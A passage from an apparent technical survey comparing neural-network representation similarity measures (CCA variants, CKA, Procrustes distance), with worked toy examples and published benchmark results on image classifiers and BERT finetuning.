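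When the two subspaces have different dimensions, the formulas above count only as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* (2022) instead counts each surplus dimension as an angle of 90°. The choice matters in a case that Raghu and colleagues describe. Subspace A has 50 dimensions. B and C each have 200 dimensions and contain all of A, but B's other 150 dimensions are noise, while C's are useful. Mean CCA with A is 1 for both B and C. A mean CCA of 1 can therefore mean that one layer's subspace contains the other's, rather than that the two are equal.

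*A Case Study of Low Ranked Self-Expressive Structures in Neural Network Representations* (Saini, Shiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure whose simplest form divides ‖Q_XᵀQ_Y‖² by the square root of the product of the two dimensions. This lowers the score when one subspace contains the other, so A and B would get 50/√(50 × 200) = 0.5. A and C would also get 0.5, because angles alone cannot distinguish noise from useful signal.

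### SVCCA and its threshold

Raghu and colleagues proposed SVCCA partly to deal with this case. It applies a singular value decomposition to each layer, keeps the fewest components that together explain 99% of the variance, and computes mean CCA on those components. Raghu and colleagues regard many of the low-variance directions as noise, and plain CCA counts these directions as heavily as any other.

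The four-input example is just above the 99% threshold. The squared singular values of X are 100 and 1, so the first component carries 100/101, or 99.01%, of the variance. SVCCA therefore keeps only u₁ at each checkpoint and gives a score of 1, indicating no change. But the formula in the appendix to Raghu and colleagues' paper adds up the singular values without squaring them. By that rule, the first component accounts for 10/11, or 91%, of the total, so SVCCA keeps both components and the score is 0.5. Two programs could both report "SVCCA at 99%" on the same activations but give different scores.

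SVCCA stays the same if either layer is rotated or uniformly scaled. Stretching individual directions can change the score by changing which components pass the threshold. Raghu and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind in image classifiers. A batch normalization layer rescales each channel separately, which would leave plain CCA at 1, but the SVCCA score between such a layer and the one before it was slightly below 1.

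The effect of dropping directions seems to depend on the network. In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on image classifiers, keeping only the directions that explain 99% of the variance raised the accuracy of mean squared CCA from 10.6% to 15.1%, and no other threshold they tried revealed the layer structure. On Transformers, the same cut lowered accuracy at all four places they tested within a sublayer, including from 95.2% to 84.7% after the residual connection, so the small directions there evidently helped to identify the layer.

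The covariance matrix of a flattened convolutional layer can be too large to decompose in practice. For the earlier layer with 96 channels at 32 × 32 positions, it has nearly 10 billion entries. To reduce the computation, Raghu and colleagues first apply a discrete Fourier transform to each channel. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of its images, and the layers wrap around at the image edges, the transformed channels covary only at matching frequencies. The matrix then splits into 1,024 blocks of 96 × 96, with about 9 million entries in all, and the canonical correlations stay the same.

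### PWCCA and its weights

PWCCA keeps all the directions but gives them unequal weights. Let hᵢ be the unit vector in the column space of X that belongs to the i-th canonical correlation, and let xⱼ be the activations of neuron j. Morcos and colleagues define the weight and the score as

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|, PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ.

In the example, h₁ = u₁ has weight 10 and h₂ = u₂ has weight 1, so PWCCA is (10 × 1 + 1 × 0)/11 ≈ 0.91, which is between mean CCA (0.5) and CKA (0.9999). Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into the share of the variance in X that a linear regression on Y can predict, which is 100/101 ≈ 0.99 here.

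Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on synthetic layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 examples. Some neurons carried a signal shared by both layers, up to a rotation, and the rest carried weaker noise unrelated between the layers. As the share of noise neurons grew, mean CCA fell sharply, SVCCA did better, and PWCCA was largely unaffected. The test assumes that weak directions are unimportant. If finetuning adds something new in a weak direction, the same weighting will largely hide it.

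The weights also make PWCCA lose most of CCA's invariance. Suppose X had three more neurons that were always silent. Rotating neuron space could spread the signal 10u₁ over neuron 1 and the three silent neurons, giving each of the four 5u₁. The total variance would stay the same, but the weight of u₁ would rise from 10 to 20, and PWCCA would rise from 0.91 to 0.95. Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as invariant to uniform scaling but not to rotation or invertible remixing.

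PWCCA isn't symmetric either, because the weights come from only one of the two layers. If neuron 2 responded ten times as strongly at the later checkpoint, weights from X would give a score of 0.91 and weights from Y would give 0.5. Kornblith and colleagues dealt with this by adding the scores from both directions.

### Example space and neuron space

CCA and its variants compare column spaces, which lie in *example space*, where each input in the probe set has an axis. Principal components lie in *neuron space*, where each neuron has an axis. "Subspace comparison" can refer to a comparison in either space, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

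*Neuron-space overlap* takes the top k principal components of each checkpoint, which are the first k columns of V_X and V_Y, and computes their projection overlap ‖V_{X,k}ᵀV_{Y,k}‖²/k. Mean squared CCA uses the same formula, but it needs the same inputs in the same order and allows the neurons to differ. Neuron-space overlap needs the same neurons in the same order, which two checkpoints of one run have, and shuffling the inputs doesn't affect it.

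Swapping the two columns of X gives a copy in which neuron 1 carries u₂ and neuron 2 carries 10u₁. The swap is a reflection of neuron space, so it changes neither the distances between inputs nor the column space, and CKA and CCA between X and the copy are both 1. But the top principal component rotates by 90 degrees, from the neuron 1 axis to the neuron 2 axis.

| Comparison | CKA | Mean squared CCA | Top-1 neuron-space overlap |
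|---|---|---|---|
| X with Y (neuron 2 separates different inputs) | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1 |
| X with its swapped copy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, neuron-space overlap is 1 even though neuron 2 responds differently to the inputs, because the variance still lies along the same neurons. The overlap does not depend on which inputs produce that variance.

Uniform scaling and constant shifts leave neuron-space overlap unchanged. Rotating both checkpoints' activations in the same way also leaves it unchanged because, as *DIVAS* notes, principal angles stay the same when both subspaces rotate together. Rotating only one checkpoint's activations generally changes the overlap, unless the rotation stays within the top k components. Stretching a single neuron's activations can also change the overlap by changing the principal components.

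### Probes and steering vectors from an earlier checkpoint

Whether a rotation matters depends on what will use the activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations. Suppose a researcher trains one on X to separate A and B from C and D, and it learns to use the sign of neuron 1. On the swapped copy, the same probe gets two of the four inputs wrong, which is no better than guessing. A newly trained probe would get all four right by using neuron 2. CKA and CCA are appropriate for checking whether a new probe could still find the information, but they can completely miss a change that makes a probe trained at the earlier checkpoint fail.

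The same issue arises with a *steering vector*, which a researcher adds to a layer's activations to change a model's behavior. In X, input A is at (5, 0.5) and input C is at (−5, 0.5), so adding (10, 0) moves C onto A. In the swapped copy, C is at (0.5, −5), and adding the same vector moves it to (10.5, −5), far from all four inputs.

A full swap is unlikely within one training run, but a partial rotation would cause a milder version of the same failure. High neuron-space overlap also doesn't guarantee an old probe will work. For example, a probe that reads the sign of neuron 2 in X gets two of the four inputs wrong in Y, even though the overlap is 1. The most direct check is to run the old probe on the new checkpoint and measure its accuracy.

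### Weight matrices are a separate comparison

Researchers also compute principal angles between weight matrices, or between their finetuning updates. *CERSA* (Ge, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main subspaces of weight matrices are 99% to 99.99% similar before and after full finetuning on most tasks. A layer's activations can still change substantially, because they also depend on the inputs and on every earlier layer, and because weights can change a great deal without leaving their subspace.

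The finetuning method that Ge and colleagues propose shows how much a model can learn while its weights stay in a fixed subspace. It freezes the main singular directions of each weight matrix it adapts and trains only a small matrix that recombines them, so the finetuned weights can't leave the subspace those directions span. A vision model finetuned this way still reached an average accuracy of 90.6% on eight image datasets, compared with 90.2% for full finetuning.

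### Choosing k and the variance threshold

The result can depend on k, the number of directions compared. For X and its swapped copy, neuron-space overlap is 0 with k = 1 and 1 with k = 2, because two components span the whole two-neuron space. Overlap is always 1 when k equals the number of neurons. The choice of k should also avoid separating two components with nearly equal variance, since a tiny change can reverse their order and change which one is included.

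A threshold sets k automatically, but k can then differ between layers and checkpoints. Ge and colleagues found that 10% to 50% of a weight matrix's dimensions, depending on the matrix, were often enough to account for most of the sum of its squared singular values. A score can therefore change just because k changed. Using the same k for both checkpoints avoids this, and reporting the score for several values of k shows whether the conclusion depends on k.

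The threshold also determines which changes the measure can detect. Saini and colleagues weight all retained directions equally to make their measure more sensitive than CKA to smaller components, but by default they keep only enough directions to explain 80% of the variance. In the four-input example, this keeps only u₁, so the score is 1. A researcher who expects finetuning to act on low-variance directions needs a threshold high enough to keep them.

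One way to justify a value of k is to test how much of the network's function the top k directions preserve. Raghu and colleagues projected a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier onto the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, and accuracy was nearly the same as with the full layer. This supports using k = 25 to study that task, but it is weaker support after finetuning on another task, which may rely on directions that the original one didn't need.

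How to interpret a principal angle depends on k. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) compares two dictionaries of directions in a language model's 3,584-dimensional activation space, one learned from the original model's activations and the other from the changes that finetuning made to them. With k = 256, the principal angles average 73.7°, which the paper treats as evidence that the two subspaces are substantially separate. But the angles between two random 256-dimensional subspaces of that space would average about 77°, so the dictionaries are slightly closer than chance.

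Users can make these choices unknowingly by accepting software defaults. The SVCCA function in Spectre's *Comparator Svcca*, part of a library for comparing models, keeps 99% of the variance but by default computes and averages only five canonical correlations. Raghu and colleagues average all the canonical correlations. If the five are the largest, as is usual in CCA, two layers that share only five directions out of hundreds would get a perfect score.

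## Why CKA weights directions by their variance

Linear CKA and mean squared CCA are the same sum with different weights. CCA weights every direction in a layer equally, while CKA weights each direction in proportion to its variance. The two scores can therefore differ greatly for the same pair of checkpoints.

### One formula for both measures

Let aᵢ be the i-th column of U in the singular value decomposition of X, and let λᵢ be the square of the i-th singular value, which is n − 1 times the variance along that component. Let bⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. The Gram matrix of X is then K = Σᵢ λᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ, so its eigenvectors are the aᵢ and its eigenvalues are the λᵢ. The inner product of aᵢaᵢᵀ and bⱼbⱼᵀ is (aᵢ · bⱼ)², which gives

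linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(aᵢ · bⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² × √Σⱼμⱼ²).

CCA begins by replacing each representation with an orthonormal basis, which sets all of these eigenvalues to 1:

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)² / k,

where k is the dimension of the smaller column space. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) accordingly describes CKA as CCA with additional normalized eigenvalue terms.

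In the four-input example, X has eigenvalues 100 (for u₁) and 1 (for u₂). A third checkpoint, Z, has columns u₁ and 10u₂. Each neuron separates the same inputs as in X, but neuron 1 now responds weakly and neuron 2 strongly. The match along u₁ contributes 100 × 1 to the numerator of CKA, and the match along u₂ contributes 1 × 100, so the CKA score is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. The CCA score is 1 because X and Z have the same column space.

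| Comparison | Change | Linear CKA | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with Y | Neuron 2 separates different inputs | 0.9999 | 0.5 |
| X with Z | The neurons exchange strengths | 0.02 | 1 |

A linear classifier can find every distinction in Z that it can find in X, but it can't find all of them in Y. CKA scores Y as more similar to X than Z is, which is the wrong order if similarity means keeping those distinctions. The ranking does match the distances between inputs, since input A is closest to B in both X and Y but closest to C in Z.

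Real layers can be even more lopsided than X. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the principal components of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on 65,705 activations. After layer 4, the first component held 93.28% of the variance and the second 0.74%. Because CKA multiplies eigenvalues, it in effect squares these shares, which gives the first component at least 99.94% of the weight. If further training kept that component and replaced all the others with uncorrelated ones of the same variance, CKA would still be at least 0.9994. That is above the 0.998 floor in *PRISM*, although that paper studied other models.

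The first component at this layer held only about 4% of the variance before training, and only 6% after the trained model's final normalization step. How much of a layer CKA can capture therefore depends on when and where researchers record the activations.

### The argument for weighting

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should depend on the relative scale of directions. Part of their case is the theorem that a measure invariant to every invertible linear map fails on wide layers. Suppose X and Y are now any two matrices with n rows and p columns, where p is at least n, and suppose both have rank n, the highest possible. The proof is short:

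1. Add p − n rows to each matrix to make square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. The top n rows of that equation are XA = Y.

An invertible remixing of the neurons thus turns X into Y. A measure that is unaffected by such remixing must give X and Y the same score against any third representation, even if X comes from a trained network and Y is random noise.

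CCA can be uninformative even on layers with fewer neurons than examples. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) compared fully connected networks with 100 to 1,000 neurons per layer on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A distance very close to CCA arranged the networks largely by the rank of their last hidden layer. A version that gave less weight to low-variance directions grouped them by depth.

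The theorem shows that a measure needs some dependence on scale, but it doesn't show that CKA has the right amount. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives how much similarity scores fall when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component. CKA falls by roughly that component's share of the squared eigenvalues. Normalized Bures similarity, which is related to Procrustes distance, falls by the component's share of the unsquared eigenvalues. For the second component of X, the drop is 1/10,001 for CKA and 1/101 for normalized Bures similarity. Both measures are invariant to rotation but not to stretching, so both avoid the problem in the theorem. Kornblith and colleagues say that other weightings may suit some settings better.

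Their next argument is that gradient descent depends on scale. Suppose we train a linear readout to predict a target from X by gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.01. Each step multiplies the error in a neuron's weight by 1 − 0.01λ. For neuron 1, where λ = 100, the error disappears after one step. For neuron 2, where λ = 1, 37% of the error remains after 100 steps. Raising the step size doesn't help much, because training diverges above 0.02. A layer that reads X will therefore learn to use neuron 1 long before neuron 2, even though it could eventually use both.

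Scale also affects how much data a readout needs. Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use earlier theory in which regression on a layer's features learns the high-variance directions first, and a direction with a hundredth of the variance needs roughly a hundred times as many examples. Across 36 image classifiers, they found a correlation of 0.85 between test accuracy and the CKA between layers and the correct labels on test images. High CKA on the training images was a less reliable indicator of test accuracy. One network had nearly perfect alignment with the training labels in its last two layers but only 75.2% test accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the best network.

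These results support weighting directions by variance to predict what a new readout will learn quickly. They are weaker evidence about what a trained network already uses, since its later layers have had a long time to learn to use low-variance directions. Optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, can also reduce the advantage of high-variance neurons.

Finally, Kornblith and colleagues argue that large components recur across random seeds. They multiplied each eigenvector of one network's Gram matrix by the Gram matrix of a network trained from a different seed. If both networks share a direction, the second matrix should stretch the vector by a similar amount without turning it much. This held for the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues but not for most of the rest. In the 64-neuron layer before the output, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the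 same as the number of image classes.

Large principal components are a good basis for comparing separately trained networks because they recur across seeds. But a direction that differs between seeds can still matter to each network, just as neuron 17 can have a different function in each.

### The layer-matching test

The best-known evidence for CKA is Kornblith and colleagues' 2019 layer-matching test. It used 10-layer convolutional image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and Transformers trained for translation. Linear CKA did far better than the other measures on the image classifiers, but not on the Transformers.

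| Measure | Correct matches, image classifiers | Correct matches, Transformers (range over four places) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| SVCCA (mean squared) | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |

The test left out the image classifiers' output layer, which left nine layers as possible matches. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time, and PWCCA and mean squared CCA did no better. On the Transformers, every measure easily beat chance. Mean squared CCA was among the best there, and it beat linear CKA at three of the four places.

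Layer width probably explains part of this reversal. If every position in a channel counts as a neuron, the first layers of the image classifiers have 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 neurons, and the probe set had 50,000 images. A random subspace of that size captures about a third of any vector's squared length, so mean squared CCA between a narrow layer and an unrelated layer this wide would be about 0.33. Wide layers can therefore look like the best match for every other layer. The Transformer layers all had the same width, and their probe set had 75,804 tokens, so the width problem largely disappeared, as did most of CKA's advantage.

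Linear CKA did beat mean squared CCA at one place in the Transformers, by 95.6% to 87.8%, just after a step that rescales each neuron separately. The scale of the activations differed between attention and feed-forward sublayers consistently across seeds, and CCA can't detect such differences.

Following a single training run is a different task from matching layers across seeds. To match layers well, a measure must ignore whatever differs between seeds, and low-variance directions differ a lot. Two checkpoints of one run share a seed, so a change in a low-variance direction may be what the researcher wants to find. Matching layers also requires only that the correct layer score higher than eight or eleven others, which usually differ from it substantially. A measure could identify the correct layer nearly every time and still misorder three checkpoints with scores between 0.998 and 1.

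### Whether variance marks what a network uses

The main objection to weighting by variance, which Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge, is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear transformation A of the activations by replacing its weights W with A⁻¹W. Two networks with activations X and Z could therefore compute the same function, even though the CKA between X and Z is 0.02.

Csiszárik and colleagues produced a milder version of this in a real image classifier. They inserted a linear layer into a trained network. The layer initially passed activations through unchanged, and they trained it to lower the CKA between its input and output while preserving the network's predictions. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. For comparison, when they used trained linear layers to connect networks from different seeds, CKA at the connection averaged about 0.9.

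They also tested whether the largest components carry the most useful information by connecting two networks through a linear layer limited to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Choosing those dimensions to preserve as much variance as possible gave lower accuracy than training them for the classification task. One of the networks had the same architecture as the classifiers in the layer-matching test.

Language models give mixed results. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions hold 90% of the variance. Quemy added small vectors of equal length to that layer's activations and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved, using a quantity called KL divergence:

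- Along the eight highest-variance directions, the average change was 0.12.
- Along eight random directions, it was 0.56.
- Along eight directions chosen for their effect on the output, it was 6.0.

Nudging every direction by the same length biases the comparison against high-variance directions, because a nudge that is tiny relative to the normal variation along a high-variance direction can be huge relative to that along a low-variance one. But Quemy also removed all variation along the top two directions, and this did essentially no harm to the model's predictions on a sample passage. So in GPT-2's final layer, CKA gives most of its weight to directions that the output hardly uses.

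The final layers of Pythia-70m and the Qwen models were different. Quemy kept only 32 dimensions and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Keeping the directions with the most variance gave a perplexity of 276 in Pythia-70m and 183 in Qwen2.5, while keeping those with the most effect on the output scores gave 285 and 189. Variance was a slightly better guide in both models, although both did much worse than when intact. All six models needed 70–90% of their dimensions to stay within 5% of their normal perplexity, so many low-variance directions mattered even where the highest-variance ones did too.

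*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a preprint from a small company, reports similar damage from dropping weak directions. Keeping only eight dimensions, with about 95% of the variance, in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Salfati proposes that a direction's importance is its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. This is a sensible correction to using variance alone, but it doesn't explain the paper's results, because Salfati also finds that sensitivity is about the same in all directions. That would make importance as concentrated as variance.

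Some of the geometric evidence is weaker than it looks. Salfati finds only 4% overlap between the 128 highest-variance directions in a middle layer of Mistral 7B and the 128 that best predict the final layer. If this is a projection overlap, the result is close to chance, because two random sets of 128 directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3%. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that the direction associated with the predicted token is nearly perpendicular to the main variance axes in ten language models, with final-layer angles averaging 73° to 82° depending on the prompts. But almost any two random directions in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular. These results suggest that high variance doesn't identify the directions used for prediction, but they don't show that prediction avoids high-variance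 directions.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a small controlled experiment with a network trained to output two features of its input. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd or even. The network learned to output both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for more of the variance in its activations. CKA would therefore give more weight to the easy feature, even though the task required both equally.

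### What linear readouts can decode

The disagreement between CKA and CCA can be restated as a disagreement about the readout, the part of the system that uses a layer's activations. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, consider a target z with one value per example. For each representation, they choose the readout weights w that maximize

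zᵀXw/n − ½wᵀGw,

where the matrix G determines what kind of readout is costly. They then take the inner product of the two readouts' outputs and average it over random targets whose values are uncorrelated between examples. After normalization, this average equals a familiar similarity score:

- If G penalizes large weights, the average is linear CKA.
- If G penalizes large outputs, the average is mean squared CCA, for layers of equal width.

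The choice of penalty matters for the target u₂, which separates A and C from B and D. With a penalty on large weights, the readout from Z is 100 times as strong as the readout from X, because recovering u₂ from X's weak neuron would take large weights. With a penalty on large outputs, the two readouts are identical. The readout from Y is zero with either penalty. Choosing CKA therefore assumes that large weights should be penalized. This is reasonable for a regularized linear probe, but less clearly so for the next layer of a trained network, which may already have the large weights required.

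Ridge regression penalizes both large weights and large outputs, which gives scores between CCA and CKA. With a penalty of strength κ on the weights, each direction's eigenvalue λ becomes λ/(λ + κ) in the CKA formula. Kornblith and colleagues derive the same formula from a regularized form of CCA. In the four-input example, it gives these scores:

| κ | X with Y | X with Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean squared CCA) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
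| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.9996 | 0.04 |
| No upper limit (linear CKA) | 0.9999 | 0.02 |

At κ = 1, the two changes look about equally large. Kornblith and colleagues decided against this family of measures for exploratory work because it isn't clear how to choose κ. Boix-Adserà and colleagues see the choice as an advantage. Their distance, GULP, is the largest disagreement between ridge regressions trained on the two representations, over all targets of limited size.

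GULP was tested on 37 image classifiers. The test gave 5,000 images random labels, fitted a ridge regression from each network's activations to those labels, and measured how far the predictions differed between networks on new images. At each regularization strength, GULP with the same strength ranked these differences best, ahead of CKA, CCA and PWCCA. The best weighting of directions therefore depended on the readout's regularization, at least for random labels.

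Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach a related conclusion by measuring how well one layer can reconstruct another. Two layers that look different when the reconstruction can only rotate and scale the activations may look identical when it can use any linear map. In fully connected image classifiers, CKA closely tracked the quality of reconstruction by rotation and scaling, with an R² of 0.937, while SVCCA had an R² of 0.650. They did not test Transformers.

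They also prove that two layers support the same tasks if each can reconstruct the other perfectly, but that two layers can support the same task without being able to reconstruct each other. The first result requires perfect reconstruction. A linear map from X can reconstruct 99% of the variance in Y, but the missing 1% contains the information that distinguishes A and D from B and C.

Cloos and colleagues found the same gap in neural recordings from monkeys. They started with random data and adjusted it to raise its CKA with a set of recordings. For one dataset, CKA came close to 1, but a decoder trained on the synthetic data still identified the monkey's current task less accurately than one trained on the real recordings. The synthetic data had matched the largest components first.

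Even good agreement between readouts is weak evidence of how a network organizes its computation. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes this point about CKA and Procrustes distance, noting that neither was meant to show that two systems work by the same mechanism.

For tracking finetuning, the average over random targets is probably the most important limitation. It weights every possible labeling of the probe set equally, while finetuning usually concerns a few particular tasks. Harvey and colleagues' method can also use a single fixed target, such as the labels of the finetuning task. With u₂ as the target, the similarity between X and Y is 0 for either penalty, even though their CKA is 0.9999.

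## Which differences each measure detects and which it ignores

Researchers can test a similarity measure by changing representations in a known way, recording how much performance changes, and checking whether the measured distance tracks the change in performance. Ding and colleagues did this for CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance, an older measure. CKA barely responded to the loss of low-variance directions, while PWCCA responded too strongly to the random seed. Procrustes distance was more consistent, but on some tests all three failed.

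### Grounding a measure in function

Ding and colleagues compare each representation in a collection with the most accurate one, recording the gap in accuracy and the distance given by the measure. They score the measure by the rank correlation between these gaps and distances, which is 1 if both put the representations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The reference has to be a good representation because two poor ones can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, which would put them far apart. Even a good measure should score well below 1, since representations differ in many ways that a single accuracy figure doesn't capture. A researcher could instead use the accuracy gap on a few probes as the distance, but this would miss any difference the probes don't test.

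*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) reports that resetting or randomizing layers a network didn't need hardly changed its accuracy, but greatly changed popular quality scores computed from the weights alone. This is evidence against using those scores to judge a network's quality.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two representations after the best rotation of one onto the other. The first step is to center both matrices and divide each by its Frobenius norm. The squared distance is then

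d² = min ‖X − YR‖²,

where the minimum is over all orthogonal matrices R. If one layer has fewer neurons, columns of zeros make up the difference.

There is no need to search for R. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀYᵀX), so the best R is the one that makes the trace largest. Let YᵀX = PSQᵀ be a singular value decomposition with singular values sᵢ. The trace equals tr(S QᵀRᵀP), and QᵀRᵀP is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore at most the sum of the sᵢ, and R = PQᵀ reaches that maximum. Since both matrices now have norm 1,

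d² = 2 − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …),

which runs from 0 to 2. The sum in brackets is a similarity between 0 and 1, and is the same as the normalized Bures similarity mentioned earlier.

CKA uses the same singular values as Procrustes distance but squares them, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out. Its numerator, ‖YᵀX‖², is s₁² + s₂² + …, so strong shared directions count for more. CCA instead gives every direction equal variance before comparing. Procrustes distance falls between CCA and CKA because it weights directions by variance, while CKA in effect weights them by squared variance.

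The first two rows below are the earlier four-input comparisons. In the third row, a layer has one direction with eigenvalue 100 and 100 weak directions with eigenvalue 1, and training replaces all 100 weak directions with new ones orthogonal to the old ones.

| Comparison | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with Y (neuron 2 separates different inputs) | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
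| X with Z (the neurons exchange strengths) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 100 weak directions replaced, one strong one kept | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Procrustes similarity between X and Y is still 0.99, so the measure only partly helps detect a change in a single weak direction. It helps much more when many weak directions change together, as in the third row.

Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between two representations is small, the readouts trained on them must agree closely on average. CKA measures this average agreement. The converse holds only if the difference between the Gram matrices is concentrated in a few directions. *Contravariance Theory* proves that CKA close enough to 1 also implies a small Procrustes distance, but the third row shows that 0.99 may not be close enough when the change is spread over many directions.

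Without normalization, Procrustes distance is invariant to rotations and reflections but not to scaling, as *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) notes. Normalizing adds invariance to uniform scaling, and centering adds invariance to shifts. With both, Procrustes distance has the same invariances as linear CKA, so the distance between X and its swapped copy is 0. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes a stricter version in which R can only reorder neurons. For two checkpoints of one run, a researcher can leave out R because the neurons already correspond. The squared distance between X and the swapped copy is then 2.

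### The seed test

If two networks differ only in their random seed, a measure should presumably rate the same layer in each as similar. Ding and colleagues took five pairs of BERT base models pretrained from different seeds, measured the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both, and averaged the results over the pairs.

Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of a model trained from a different seed than from any other layer of its own model. The seed had more effect than even large differences in depth. CKA did better, placing layer 7 of the other model closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance was in between, and distinguished a change of layer from a change of seed only when the layers were at least four or five apart.

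Ding and colleagues suggest that the random seed mostly affects unimportant principal components, and that successive layers of a network tend to preserve those components. CCA-based measures may give them too much weight, which would make layers of the same network look similar and different networks look dissimilar.

### The deletion test

The second test checks for the opposite fault. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of a BERT base layer one by one, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. They counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the distance between models with different seeds.

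For the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted at the threshold | Components left, of 768 | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

By the time CKA passed the threshold, the probe had lost more than half its advantage over guessing. CKA reacts late because it squares the eigenvalues, which gives the smaller components almost no weight. The Procrustes similarity between a layer and its truncated copy is the square root of the share of variance kept, so it falls sooner.

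However, the threshold is a convention, and CKA can detect smaller changes. CKA between the original layer and its truncated copy falls with every deleted component, though the first drops are tiny. A researcher who follows a single network doesn't have to account for differences between seeds, so a drop much smaller than the threshold could still be informative if it exceeds the sampling error.

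### How well distances track accuracy

Ding and colleagues then turned both tests into benchmarks and added others based on *out-of-distribution* accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. These are the rank correlations (Spearman's) between distance and accuracy gap:

| What varies | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: pretraining seed, layer | Probe on question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
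| BERT: pretraining seed, layer | Probe on sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: pretraining seed, components deleted | Probe on sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: finetuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| BERT: pretraining and finetuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT: pretraining and finetuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
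| Image classifier: seed, layer | Probe on CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | n/a |
| Image classifier: seed, layer | Probe on house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | n/a |
| Image classifier: seed | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | n/a |

PWCCA has no scores for the image classifiers because their layers had more neurons than there were examples. On the six language tests, the average scores are 0.580 for Procrustes, 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. Procrustes does not come first on most of the tests, but it has the highest average because its score is never far below the best.

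CKA scores low in the deletion benchmark because the collection mixes 14 levels of deletion with ten pretraining seeds, and CKA's distances between seeds are larger than its distances for all but the heaviest deletions. This disrupts the ordering by number of components deleted. If the collection held only truncated copies of one network, CKA, Procrustes and mean CCA would all order them perfectly, because all three fall with each deletion. Differences between seeds are also absent within a single training run.

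### Models finetuned from the same starting point

The benchmark closest to finetuning used 100 BERT models that other researchers had finetuned on MNLI from the same pretrained weights, changing only the finetuning seed. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary MNLI sentences, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. HANS is a set of misleading sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer".

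The measures differed most in the later layers:

| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.361 | 0.405 | 0.388 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.647 | 0.653 |
| 9 | 0.589 | 0.419 | 0.641 | 0.662 |
| 12 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.574 | 0.609 |

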